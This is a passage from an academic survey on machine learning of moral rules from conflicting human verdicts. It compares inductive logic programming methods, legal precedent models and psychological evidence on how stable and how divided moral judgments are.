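The learner receives answer sets that the finished program must have and others it must not have, with a certainty level for each statement. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a pregnant patient is vomiting and two medicines are available. Medicine A is slightly more certain to relieve vomiting than medicine B but carries a much more certain risk of malnutrition. The existing rules prescribe B if the patient has not taken A. From one example of each treatment, the method can learn the missing rule, which prescribes A if the patient has not taken B. The program then has one answer set for each treatment, with certainty levels for the benefit and the harm.

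The same structure could hold two verdicts on case B, but the designer would have to give each verdict its own statement. Hu and colleagues prove that no answer set of such a program can contain every statement in another. The sets {averts_danger, wrong} and {averts_danger} therefore cannot both be answer sets, so the absence of `wrong` cannot serve as the second verdict. If the designer adds the statement `permissible`, the program could contain the rules "wrong if not permissible" and "permissible if not wrong", each with its own level. ILASP's choice rules do not have this restriction.

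Their method is not yet ready for a real panel. A solution has to satisfy every example, so one mistaken example can do as much damage as in strict ILP. Hu and colleagues tested their program on randomly generated tasks with ordinary rules, which have no levels of certainty.

### What courts do with conflicting precedents

Courts have to decide new cases even when earlier decisions conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives the example of a case that is at least as strong for the plaintiff as one the plaintiff won, and at least as strong for the defendant as one the defendant won, so the facts alone leave the right decision uncertain.

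A common formal model of precedent requires each new decision to keep the whole record consistent. If the record already contains a contradiction, no decision can do that, so the model forbids every decision. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops a weaker requirement, suggested by the philosopher John Horty, that a new decision add no new inconsistency. Under this requirement, a contradiction in one part of the record doesn't spread to the rest, and Canavotto proves that the court always has a permitted decision. In each case, the court either must decide for a particular side or may decide for either.

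In *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, Morello and Ciabattoni apply this work to machine ethics. They imagine a robot that treats people's questionnaire answers as precedents, even when the answers conflict. A strict version of their model gives a verdict only if at least one applicable precedent supports it and none opposes it. A majority version gives the verdict that most applicable precedents support.

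In the running example, suppose that lack of consent and being paid count towards "wrong", while consent and averted danger count against it. A "wrong" verdict on one case then supports "wrong" on another if the second case has all the first's factors for "wrong" and no factors against it that the first lacks. The same rule applies to the opposite verdict, with the factors for and against swapped. In a new case, E, someone accepts payment for a disclosure that is otherwise like case B.

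| Case | Precedents for "wrong" | Precedents for "not wrong" | Strict version | Majority version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 1 | No verdict | Wrong |
| B | 5 | 8 | No verdict | Not wrong |
| C | 0 | 13 | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| E | 5 | 0 | Wrong | Wrong |

A verdict on one case can also support a verdict on the other. Case B involved a danger that could excuse the disclosure, and case A did not. The five judges who condemned the disclosure in case B therefore also support "wrong" on case A, and the dissenter on case A also supports "not wrong" on case B.

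The strict version gives no verdict on case A because one judge dissents, but it labels case E wrong based on five judges' verdicts. None of the "not wrong" verdicts apply to case E, because nobody in those cases was paid. The other seven judges might still approve of the disclosure.

Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, measured what is lost when a method withholds a verdict. They used 201 US court decisions on whether the police had grounds to keep detaining a driver they suspected of carrying drugs. Their new method, LOPA, gives a precedent more weight if other courts have usually decided in line with it. They also tested a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that always gives an answer. For each of 30 random splits of the data, they trained each method on 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest.

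| Method | Cases decided | F1 on decided cases | F1 with a default answer for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 69% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Majority | 83% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| LOPA | 86% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Random forest | 100% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The strict method scored highest on the cases it decided, partly because those cases were easier. When the researchers assigned the more common outcome to the undecided cases, the strict method came last. Withholding a verdict therefore helps only if something better than a default answer handles the undecided cases.

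LOPA also reports its confidence, so a user can set the confidence level required for a decision. In one case it correctly followed a single reliable precedent over two less reliable ones. But it measures reliability by agreement with other decisions, so it would rate a consistent minority of moral judges as unreliable, as the Dawid–Skene method did with group 1.

Courts can also resolve a conflict between precedents by considering the rank of the courts and the dates of their decisions. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) identifies conditions under which these determine which precedent to follow. The judgments of a moral panel may have dates too, but its members have no ranks unless the designer assigns them.

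### Acting when the verdict is divided

In case B, a program acting for the person who knows the secret must either reveal the secret or stay silent, even if it reports a conflict. If the program does nothing because it has no verdict, the secret is not revealed, which is what group 1 recommends.

This objection shows that a program needs a rule for acting as well as a rule for judging. Keeping the two separate lets people see how the program breaks a tie and change the tie-break without relearning the moral rules. In the penalty approach, by contrast, one changed vote or a different weight on rule length could reverse the result on case B without the user noticing.

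One such rule is to refer disputed cases to a person, which fits Anderson and Anderson's view that machines should not decide where ethicists disagree. The designer can set the threshold for referral by weighing the harm of a mistaken action against the burden of asking. If a mistaken action is ten times as bad as asking, the program should ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 10%. If the share of dissenting judges is used as a rough estimate of that chance, the program would act on case A, where 8% dissented, and ask about case B, where 42% did. But a vote share is not a chance of error, so it is more honest to present the threshold as a policy on how much disagreement to tolerate.

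Referral takes time, though, and the danger in case B may be minutes away. Another possible rule is to take the more cautious option. If the danger is not immediate, that is silence, because the speaker can still tell later but can't take a disclosure back. If the danger is immediate, silence can be just as irreversible, and neither option is more cautious. Both groups may also accept a third option, such as warning the person in danger without revealing whose secret it was.

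When the program has no time, nobody to ask and no third option, it has to follow one side. It could follow the majority and disclose the secret, but its record of the decision should still show that five of the twelve judges considered disclosure wrong.

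## Do conflicting moral judgments look like random mistakes?

One person might treat conflicting verdicts as noise, while another learns separate rules for each group. They can agree on every verdict in the running example, but they disagree about why the judges conflict. Psychologists have gathered evidence on that question. Treating conflict as noise is safest when mistakes don't depend on the kind of case or the judge.

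### Why independent mistakes cancel out

Suppose each of n judges gives the wrong verdict on a case with probability e, independently of the others. On average, the correct verdict leads by n(1 − 2e) votes. Chance typically shifts that lead by about 2√(n × e × (1 − e)) votes in either direction. If e is below 50%, the lead grows in proportion to n while the chance variation grows only with √n, so the majority of a large enough panel will almost always be right. If judges err 30% of the time, the correct verdict leads by an average of 4.4 votes among 11 judges, with a typical variation of 3.0. Among 101 judges, the average lead is 40.4 votes and the typical variation is 9.2.

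Judges can also err 30% of the time in less convenient ways. Perhaps they err on only 10% of ordinary cases but on 60% of a difficult kind, which makes up two-fifths of the total. Or perhaps they all learned their principles from one teacher, who is wrong about 30% of cases. These are the chances that the majority is wrong about a case picked at random:

| Judges | Independent mistakes | Mistakes tied to a kind of case | Mistakes copied from one teacher |
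|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 28% | 30% |
| 11 | 8% | 30% | 30% |
| 101 | 0.001% | 39% | 30% |

On the difficult kind of case, each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding judges makes a wrong majority more likely. The chance rises from 60% with one judge to 98% with 101. The teacher's pupils all vote the same way, so adding more of them doesn't change the chance of a wrong majority.

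Most panels probably fall in between. If the mistakes of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the average of n verdicts is only as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, twelve judges are about as reliable as 2.8 independent judges, and no panel, however large, is more reliable than 3.3. Randomly flipped labels, like those in the tests described earlier, are essentially uncorrelated.

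### How often people contradict themselves

If a judge answers the same question differently a week later, the conflict can't come from a difference between judges. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, looked for such changes by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the questions appeared in every session. The analysis covered 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

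Three of the repeated questions in the second study were easy, and over 99% of all answers to them favoured the same patient. People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on these questions, but only 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. With 52 people, each of those last averages is uncertain by about four percentage points either way. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six questions.

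Few of these changes look like slips. In the second study, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back on less than 2% of the repeated questions. Answers that differed from a person's usual choice also took longer, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 on one of the questions. The closeness of the decision mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much priority each person gave to each patient, and people changed their answers more often when the two patients had nearly equal priority.

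Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, found similar instability in dilemmas about killing one person to save five. They asked 288 people to rate six such acts on a seven-point scale, from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and to rate them again six to eight days later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.72). On average, 14% of people crossed the midpoint on a given dilemma. The rate ranged from 8% (5% to 11%) to 20% (16% to 26%) across dilemmas, and 54% of people reversed at least one of their six judgments. Judgments about such extreme dilemmas don't seem to be unusually unstable. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), they were about as stable as answers to two moral questionnaires.

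Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little sign that participants had changed their minds after thinking the dilemmas over. When 241 of them returned for a third round, those who had shifted a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of shifting again (2.4 to 4.0), whereas a change made for good reasons should usually last. Only 16% of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any dilemma, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

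These findings support asking a judge the same question several times and using the most common answer. Suppose each answer departs from the judge's settled view with probability e, independently of the other answers. Two answers then differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a reversal rate of 14% implies that e is about 7.6%. The majority of three answers would depart from the settled view only about 1.6% of the time. Repetition helps much less when the judge finds the case a close call, because e is then near 50%. In that case, an open verdict describes the judge's view better than either answer does.

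Instability of this size could easily explain the lone "not wrong" on case A in the running example, although people waver less on easy cases. If all twelve judges shared the same settled view and e were 7.6%, the chance of at least one stray verdict would be 61%, but the chance of five or more would be only about 0.1%. The five-to-seven split on case B is therefore much harder to explain this way, unless the case is a close call for most of the judges.

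In the kidney data, 53% of all answers to one question favoured one patient and 47% the other. People gave their own more common answer 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each had been tossing a coin. So most people firmly favoured one patient, but they disagreed about which. Asking them again would not remove that disagreement, which supports using separate rule sets.

In another of Boerstler and colleagues' results, people look almost as inconsistent with themselves as with strangers, but the comparison probably understates how much more they agree with themselves. Two statistical models of the same person, each trained on a single session, agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. However, the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions. With one session per model, even a simulated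 judge who followed a fixed policy reached only 89%.

Averaging can also hide a real change of view. In the larger kidney study, Keswani and colleagues found that many of the more consistent participants came to rely more on the feature they considered most important, whether through reflection or fatigue. Another 153 of the 404 participants were unstable both in their repeated answers and in their overall pattern of choices. Models trained on one session of these people's answers mostly became worse at predicting their later ones. If a judge's answers move steadily in one direction, the latest ones may be a better guide than the average.

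### Mistakes that judges share

Asking more people, or the same people more often, does not help when something irrelevant pushes all of them the same way. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of the research, lists several such influences, including how disgusted or clean a person feels when judging. The wording of a case can have a similar effect, called a framing effect. Earlier experiments on wording compared different groups of people, which makes it hard to tell how many individuals would change their answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore tested four framing effects by showing both versions to the same people.

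If all twelve judges read the same slanted description, their mistakes are correlated, and treating those mistakes as random noise will leave the slant in the learned rules. Varying the presentation lets some of these shared mistakes cancel out. Both kidney studies did this by shuffling the order of the patients and their features. The finding supports averaging each judge's answers over different presentations of a case as well as different days.

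Judges also influence one another. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, took 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In an experiment with 2,159 participants, each person judged two of the dilemmas, and some then saw the forum users' votes but not their arguments. Among people who saw the votes, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed the verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% among people who saw nothing about others' views. For judgments that turned out to be in the minority, the figure was 27.3%.

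When verdicts are public, a tally therefore has fewer independent opinions than votes, and the majority may look larger than it would in private. A designer who wants to add up penalties should collect each judge's verdict before that judge sees anyone else's.

### Differences between countries and groups

The best-known evidence on how moral judgments differ around the world comes from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. According to Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, about 2.3 million people made 40 million decisions, and the published analysis covered the 130 countries with at least 100 responses.

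*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* summarises the results as nine preferences that people all over the world shared. The strongest were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Countries fell into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters that weighted these preferences differently. People in the Western cluster, for instance, were much more likely to have a strong preference for saving the larger number. A later survey, *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, found that Japanese respondents preferred protecting pedestrians much more strongly than British respondents did, which fits the difference between the Eastern and Western clusters.

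*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) found the same combination of agreement and difference in 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. The qualitative pattern was the same in every country, but the strength of the preferences varied substantially.

This evidence supports separate rule sets that differ only in limited ways. The countries share most of their concerns, so a learner could use the same concerns for everyone and learn only the weights separately, as with the weak constraints described earlier.

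But a country's average may be a poor guide to an individual judge's views, and other demographic labels can be just as poor. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of moral attitudes to "canceling", scored its annotators on five moral concerns and found no statistically significant relationship between these scores and their demographic traits. It instead grouped them by their answers to a moral questionnaire, which is close to grouping judges by the principles they endorse.

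### Disagreement about everyday cases

Annotators disagree about ordinary moral questions even when they are clearly paying attention. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) had three people judge 100 everyday dilemmas after showing them the consequences of each action. Any two of them agreed on the preferable action 65% to 69% of the time. Half of their answers would match by chance, so the paper also reports Fleiss' κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ was 0.32 to 0.36 for the preferable action, but 0.92 when the same three people judged what would benefit the person described in the dilemma. Careless annotators would have had low agreement on both questions. These annotators disagreed about what was right overall, which is better evidence for leaving the verdict open than for treating the minority answer as a mistake.

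Showing people a picture of the situation does not settle such disagreements either, though richer descriptions can still help. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023) presents about 2,200 combinations of an image and an action, chosen to show how the setting can make an ordinary act wrong. Annotators disagreed on about half of them, and on 10% they used all three available verdicts.

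In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compiled a larger collection from the Reddit forum that Chen and colleagues used, with 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments. They sorted the dilemmas into bands by the size of the majority, from 50% to 100%, and found roughly equal numbers in each band. Near-even splits were therefore about as common as near-unanimity, although people may be more likely to post a dilemma when the answer isn't obvious.

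*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 626,714 judgments on 32,766 stories from the forum. Commenters chose one of five labels: the story's author, someone else, everybody or nobody was in the wrong, or more information was needed. Half of the stories had eight judgments or fewer, so the most popular label may depend on who happened to comment. Lourie and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor that knew what share of the community would choose each label, but not who had commented, would have an F1 score of only about 0.71. A majority label based on a few votes is thus partly due to chance, and a learner that must reproduce it will fit some of that noise.

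Lourie and colleagues also compared ways of training language models on these judgments, measuring the error in the predicted vote shares. Their stronger model had an error of 1.043 when trained on the majority label and 1.027 when trained on the vote shares, which modestly supports graded verdicts. Treating every vote as a separate example gave 1.045, no better than the majority label. They suspect that stories with thousands of votes had too much influence. Penalties based on vote shares would avoid this problem in ILASP.

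Several features of a case help to predict disagreement:

- **Close trade-offs.** In both kidney studies, the questions on which people disagreed most with one another were also the ones on which they contradicted themselves most.
- **Topic.** *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) compares five datasets, including one of everyday social norms, and concludes that the subject matter influences how much annotators disagree.
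- **The range of values involved.** Russo and colleagues extracted the moral values that people mentioned when they explained their verdicts, and found a greater variety in the more divided cases.

The third finding is a reason to describe cases in more detail. If one judge mentions loyalty and another mentions safety, the designer can record both as features, and the learner may find a rule about when each prevails. However, a feature that predicts disagreement may not predict the verdict. For example, a feature that marks a case as a close trade-off can help predict that judges will split without indicating which side to favor.

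### Recent research on label variation

Many researchers who study human judgments about language now use the term "human label variation" for disagreement that is not error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two datasets of preferences between AI responses, and that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) examines judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. Some pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed with each other, and much of the variation came from stable individual tendencies. Random mistakes would not produce such patterns, so this finding also supports separate rule sets, although the task was not a moral one.

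*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the third edition of Learning with Disagreements, a shared task in which research teams compare results on the same data. The task's two parts turn two of the treatments into measurable goals. In one, a system must predict the share of annotators who chose each label, which corresponds to a graded verdict. In the other, it must predict how a particular annotator labelled an item, which corresponds to separate rule sets. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), an entry in the competition, explains that the scoring depends on the type of label. For yes-or-no labels, the task uses the error rate to score predictions about individual annotators and the distance between predicted and actual shares to score predictions about the group.

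The two goals can support each other. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) used large language models to predict each annotator's labels, then combined the predictions into shares that were about as accurate as those from other methods. This does not always work, as Ren and colleagues found with the tweets they studied.

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) observes that most work treats label variation as either signal or noise, and assumes neither from the start. The kidney studies support that caution, since the same people showed both lasting differences from one another and unexplained changes from day to day.

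### Using these datasets with ILP

No ILP system appears to have learned from any of these datasets. Keswani and colleagues list several uses of the Moral Machine data, including voting systems, Bayesian statistics and tests of language models, but none involves ILP. The Reddit stories would be hard to use, because someone would first have to translate each one into logical facts.

The kidney comparisons would be much easier to use with ILASP because they already consist of named features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependents, and each answer records which of two options a person prefers. ILASP learned each person's preferences about cars from examples of the same form, using fewer than the 60 in one session of the kidney studies. With the repeated questions, researchers could also test whether ILASP's rules cover the answer a person usually gives and not the occasional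 stray one. Random label flips don't allow this test.

### Can a stable judgment still be mistaken?

Consistent disagreement does not show that both sides are right. *The Relativistic Car*, on the ethics of self-driving vehicles, describes two ways to interpret such disagreement. When most people in one culture believe an act is right and most people in another believe it is wrong, a relativist concludes that the act is right for members of the first culture and wrong for members of the second. A universalist holds that it must be right for both or wrong for both, because a culture's beliefs about an act do not determine whether it is right. On the universalist view, one of the two groups in the running example is wrong about case B, however carefully its members apply their principle.

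Universalists have a good argument from history. For centuries, many people consistently and confidently judged slavery permissible. Wide agreement doesn't guarantee that a judgment is right either. In the Moral Machine, people around the world shared nine preferences, one of which was for sparing people of high social status over those of low status. Someone who thinks that every life counts equally has no reason to give up that view just because the opposite preference is popular.

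*Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) draws on value pluralism, the view that people can hold different but legitimate moral values, to argue that conflicting judgments need not involve any error. The paper also describes a bias called naive realism, the tendency to see one's own views as objective and opposing views as biased or misinformed. A designer who is sure that one group has made a mistake may be showing this bias.

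Even if the universalist is right, adding up penalties will not correct a mistake that the larger group makes. To correct it, the designer needs a reason that does not depend on the number of votes, such as a fact that one group overlooked or a principle that both groups accept. Separate rule sets would still accurately record what each group believes, and the designer could compare them to see which principle to argue about.

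## Telling an error, an exception and a group difference apart

The consent rule does not cover eight verdicts, one on case A and seven on case B. A designer could dismiss the seven as mistakes, add an exception for averted danger, or conclude that group 2 has its own principle. All three readings fit the same 36 verdicts, so the designer has to choose between them on other grounds.

### Looking for a pattern in the uncovered verdicts

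ILP researchers took up part of this problem in the early 1990s. In *Experiments in Non-Monotonic Learning* (1991), Bain worked on learning rules whose conclusions new facts can overturn. A year later, Srinivasan, Muggleton and Bain addressed the problem directly in *Distinguishing exceptions from noise in non-monotonic learning*. Shakerin and colleagues credit Srinivasan's group with observing that noise has no pattern, whereas exceptions may have one that the learner can describe in the terms it already uses for its rules. Their own program, FOLD, relies on the same idea.

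In *Compression, Significance, and Accuracy*, Muggleton, Srinivasan and Bain (1992) measured how much a hypothesis compresses the data. They imagined a simple computer that reads an input tape and writes an output tape. The input tape holds the hypothesis and the proofs that lead from it to the examples, and the output tape holds the examples. The hypothesis compresses the examples if the input is shorter than the output. Where the hypothesis gives the wrong label, the input tape must also carry a correction code that switches the label, so every error makes the input longer.

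A simplified calculation shows how comparing description lengths separates exceptions from noise. Suppose a rule contradicts 4 of 32 verdicts. There are 35,960 ways to choose four verdicts from 32, so listing the four to correct takes about 15 bits. If those four are exactly the verdicts given on cases with one of eight recorded features, naming the feature takes only 3 bits, so an exception is the shorter description. If they have nothing in common, the list is the shortest description available, and the learner treats the four verdicts as noise.

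Muggleton and colleagues tested their compression criterion on three kinds of data. It reliably identified noise they had added as incompressible, and it picked out more of the significant rules than other statistical tests did.

For moral verdicts, though, compression separates random conflict from systematic conflict, but a systematic conflict may be an error or a group difference rather than an exception. If four judges misread a case because its description was slanted, their verdicts compress well. The verdicts of a group with its own principle also compress well, provided the records identify its members. And a real exception looks like noise if nobody recorded the feature that sets it apart.

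### When FOLD stops looking

FOLD uses a simpler test. It learns an exception from the cases that contradict its rule if any condition has an information gain above zero. Otherwise, it treats the leftover examples as noise and lists examples by name.

The size of the gain makes no difference to that decision. Take the twelve verdicts on case A, and suppose that all twelve judges also said "not wrong" about case D, in which someone keeps a secret. FOLD first learns that disclosures are wrong. If the records show that only the dissenter on case A answered at night, the condition `night` has a gain of log₂ 12, or about 3.6, and FOLD adopts it:

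```
wrong(X) :- disclosure(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X)   :- night(X).
```

One verdict was enough to create this exception. Without a record of the time, no condition can separate the dissenter's verdict from the other eleven. FOLD then can't form an exception, so it lists the eleven "wrong" verdicts by name, and the program would no longer class a new disclosure as wrong. Shakerin and colleagues prove that FOLD's finished rules always cover every positive example and no negative one. That guarantee is desirable when the labels are right, but FOLD can meet it here only by dropping a rule that eleven of twelve judges support.

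### How large a majority an exception needs

ILASP can leave a verdict uncovered, so it needs a stronger reason to learn an exception. The condition follows from the scoring formula that Law and colleagues use. Suppose an exception adds L literals to a rule, and each verdict has penalty p. Of the verdicts on the cases it applies to, k agree with the exception and m agree with the default. Adding the exception covers the k verdicts and uncovers the m, so the score changes by

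L − p(k − m).

The exception lowers the score only if p(k − m) > L.

On case B, seven verdicts support the exception for averted danger and five oppose it. The exception adds one literal, and with a penalty of 1, the margin of 2 outweighs that addition, so ILASP learns the exception. If the panel had seven judges and split four to three, the margin would be 1, and the rules with and without the exception would tie.

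The table gives the smallest number of votes that would establish an exception on a single case.

| Judges | One extra literal, penalty 1 | Three extra literals, penalty 1 | Either length, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 (71%) | 6 (86%) | 4 (57%) |
| 12 | 7 (58%) | 8 (67%) | 7 (58%) |
| 120 | 61 (51%) | 62 (52%) | 61 (51%) |

So a carefully worded exception, such as one that requires the danger to be serious, imminent and otherwise unavoidable, needs 86% support on a small panel and barely more than half on a large one. This threshold is the burden of proof for departing from the default. A designer who accepts the standard penalty sets that burden without considering it. The choice is partly ethical because it determines how many people must judge an act permissible before the program classifies it as permissible.

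Panel size and penalty size are also interchangeable in the formula, so doubling every penalty is equivalent to adding a copy of every judge. These copies add no new evidence, unlike twelve additional real judges.

A designer can choose p openly by stating how often judges are likely to be mistaken. Sharma and colleagues criticise other ILP approaches for giving users no explicit way to state such beliefs. Under the probabilistic reading of penalties given earlier, an error rate of one in three gives a penalty of 1. If the designer thinks case B is so close that judges err 45% of the time, the penalty falls to about 0.29, and even a one-literal exception needs a margin of four votes, or eight to four. If judges err one time in ten, a margin of one is enough.

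There is some reason to require more than the minimum evidence before accepting an exception based on few verdicts. Ali and Pazzani (1992), in *HYDRA*, discuss how learned rules that cover few examples can account for a large share of a learner's errors, and noisy data produce many such rules. But in ethics a strict threshold could reject justified exceptions, because the cases that justify them may be rare and serious.

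A minority cannot establish an exception on a single case, because when k is smaller than m, the exception raises the score at any penalty. But margins add up across cases. An exception that seven judges support unanimously in one case and reject by four to three in another has a total margin of six, so ILASP can adopt it for both. At a penalty of 1, adding a literal to exclude the second case would leave the score unchanged.

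### Why a group condition is easier to satisfy

This obstacle doesn't arise for a rule that applies to only one group, because the rule doesn't affect the other group's verdicts. Group 1's extra rule from the shared task adds three literals and covers five verdicts without losing coverage of any others, so the condition is 5p > 3, where p is the penalty. With a penalty of 1, a group whose members agree needs four members to get its own rule, and with a penalty of 10 it needs one.

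This helps a minority with a real principle, but it also favors rules based on meaningless labels. Suppose the records label some judges for a reason unrelated to morality, such as having a birthday on an even date. Some of the labeled judges will have said "wrong" about case B and some "not wrong". The learner gains from adding a rule for these judges whenever those who said "wrong" outnumber those who said "not wrong" by more than 3/p, and it can also write a rule for the judges without the label.

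If each judge has the label with a probability of one half, the chance that one of these rules lowers the score is about 0.6% with a penalty of 1 and 39% with a penalty of 10. At the higher penalty, three such labels would give at least one accidental group its own rule about 77% of the time. High penalties are useful for small panels, as earlier examples showed, but they leave almost no protection against these accidental rules. Before looking at the verdicts, the designer should therefore decide which facts about judges could plausibly matter and leave out the rest.

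The score also cannot be used to tell a group difference from an exception that depends on how each judge pictured the case. In the earlier example where only group 2 assumed that disclosure was the only way to avert the danger, `group1` and `not only_way` mark the same five verdicts on case B. The version without the group label scores better only because it is shorter. To find out which version is true, the designer has to ask the judges what they were thinking.

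### Asking the same judge again

The most direct way to test for a slip is to ask the judge the same question again. Suppose one judge in ten sincerely thinks the disclosure in case A is permissible, and each answer has a 7.6% chance of departing from the judge's settled view, the rate estimated earlier from repeated dilemmas. After a single "not wrong", the probability that the judge means it is 57%. A second "not wrong" raises this to 94%, while a "wrong" returns it to 10%.

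These figures depend on the two answers being independent. A judge who remembers the first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, so the two questions should be asked some days apart, and the case should look a little different the second time.

The designer should re-ask judges on both sides of a case, or at least a random sample of both, rather than only the judges whose verdicts the rule leaves uncovered. If the designer re-asks the five who said "wrong" about case B but not the seven who said "not wrong", any changed answer will shrink the minority, and slips in the majority will go unnoticed.

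If a judge gives the same verdict when asked again, it is probably not a slip. It could still reflect an exception, a group with different principles or a lasting misunderstanding, since all three produce stable answers. For example, a judge who thinks "wrong" means "against professional rules" will misread the question the same way in a second round and give the same answer.

### Asking for reasons

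Judges' reasons can help distinguish between explanations when their verdicts fit more than one. The dissenter on case A might say, "I thought the person had agreed to it", which points to an error. A member of group 2 might say that nothing else would have prevented the harm, which suggests an exception and identifies a feature to record. If a member of group 1 replies that danger never releases anyone from a promise, that judge has considered the exception and rejected it, so better case descriptions are unlikely to end the disagreement.

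Argument-based machine learning, which Martin Možina and colleagues developed in the 2000s, uses such reasons to constrain the rules it learns. An expert explains why a particular training example has its label, and the learner must cover that example with a rule that uses the stated reason. The method concentrates on examples that the current rules handle badly, so the expert does not have to explain the whole dataset.

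This would remove some of the accidental rules described above. If the dissenter gives consent as the reason for the verdict on case A, a rule that covers the case by mentioning the time of day is no longer acceptable, however well it scores. A reason can also break a tie, such as the one between the two hypotheses with group labels that scored 7 earlier. In one of them, group 1 objected to disclosures *because* they averted danger, and one judge's explanation would be enough to rule that hypothesis out.

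The designer has to distinguish reasons that describe the case from reasons that describe the judge. Somebody can check whether "There was no other way to warn them" is true of a new case, so the learner can use it as an ordinary feature. "Promises matter more to me than safety" describes the judge. If it were recorded as a fact about case B, it would help the learner fit that judge's verdict, but it would be useless for a new case until someone specified whose priorities to follow.

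The reasons judges give are also weaker evidence than they appear, because a judge may invent a respectable explanation after reaching a verdict or repeat one common in their profession. One check is to change the feature the judge cited and ask for a new verdict. If a member of group 2 says that the danger justified the disclosure, but gives the same verdict when there is no danger, the explanation was incomplete at best.

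### Adding features and counting what remains

When several verdicts share one description, a rule can at best cover the more common one. Counting the verdicts left over under different descriptions shows how much of the conflict each addition could explain:

| What the rules may mention | Fewest possible uncovered verdicts |
|---|---|
| Consent | 8 |
| Consent and the judge's group | 8 |
| Consent and averted danger | 6 |
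| Consent, averted danger and the judge's group | 1 |

Recording the group label does not help unless the danger is also recorded, because cases A and B otherwise look identical. Once both are recorded, the dissent on case A is the only verdict left to explain.

The eight verdicts therefore shouldn't be divided into a number of exceptions and a number of group differences, because the counts depend on which piece of information is added first. If danger is added first, it explains two verdicts and the group label explains five more. If the group label is added first, it explains none and danger then explains seven. The groups differ over whether there is an exception, so neither piece of information explains much by itself, and a designer who tests one addition at a time could discard both.

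A fall in the number of uncovered verdicts does not prove that the new feature matters, either. Adding a feature can never increase the minimum, and with so few cases almost any feature reduces it. If case A had happened on a Monday and case B on a Tuesday, recording the day would also have reduced the count from eight to six.

New cases can separate the two explanations. The designer could write eight pairs of cases, with the two members of each pair identical except that one averts a serious danger. If danger made no difference to the judges, "not wrong" might still be more common on the dangerous side of any one pair by chance, but the probability of that happening in all eight pairs would be about 1 in 256. (This assumes that each pair is equally likely to lean either way and that none ties.)

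### Predicting verdicts the learner has not seen

Another check is to hide some verdicts, learn rules from the rest and predict the hidden ones. An exception should improve predictions for judges left out of training. So should a group rule, as long as the judge's group is known. A rule that memorises one judge's slips should not improve predictions for any judge.

The running example is small enough to work through by hand. The first test below hides one judge's verdict on case B, has the learner predict it from the remaining data, and repeats this for each of the twelve judges. The second hides all three of a judge's verdicts at once, as if that judge were new to the panel. All penalties are 100, so that even three verdicts can support a rule.

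| What the program learns | Hidden verdicts on case B (12) | All verdicts of new judges (36) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate rule set for each judge | 4 right | No prediction |
| One rule set for everyone | 7 right | 30 right |
| Group rules, with the new judge's group known | 12 right | 35 right |
| Group rules, with the new judge's group unknown | Not applicable | 30 right |

Separate rule sets for each judge fit the training verdicts perfectly but make the worst predictions. When a judge's verdict on case B is hidden, the other two verdicts give no information about how that judge treats averted danger. Eleven judges get the consent rule, which is right for only four of them. The twelfth gets an empty rule set, which is also wrong.

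Group rules do much better, but they don't improve predictions for a new judge whose group is unknown. The program can then do no better than follow the larger group, which gives the same 30 correct answers as the pooled rule. If the designer can ask a new judge one question before making predictions, a question about a case like B would be the most useful.

The test is fair only if the group labels are assigned without using the hidden verdicts. If a program grouped the judges by their answers on case B, predicting those answers from the groups would succeed automatically. Labels based on profession, or on a principle the judge endorsed beforehand, avoid this problem.

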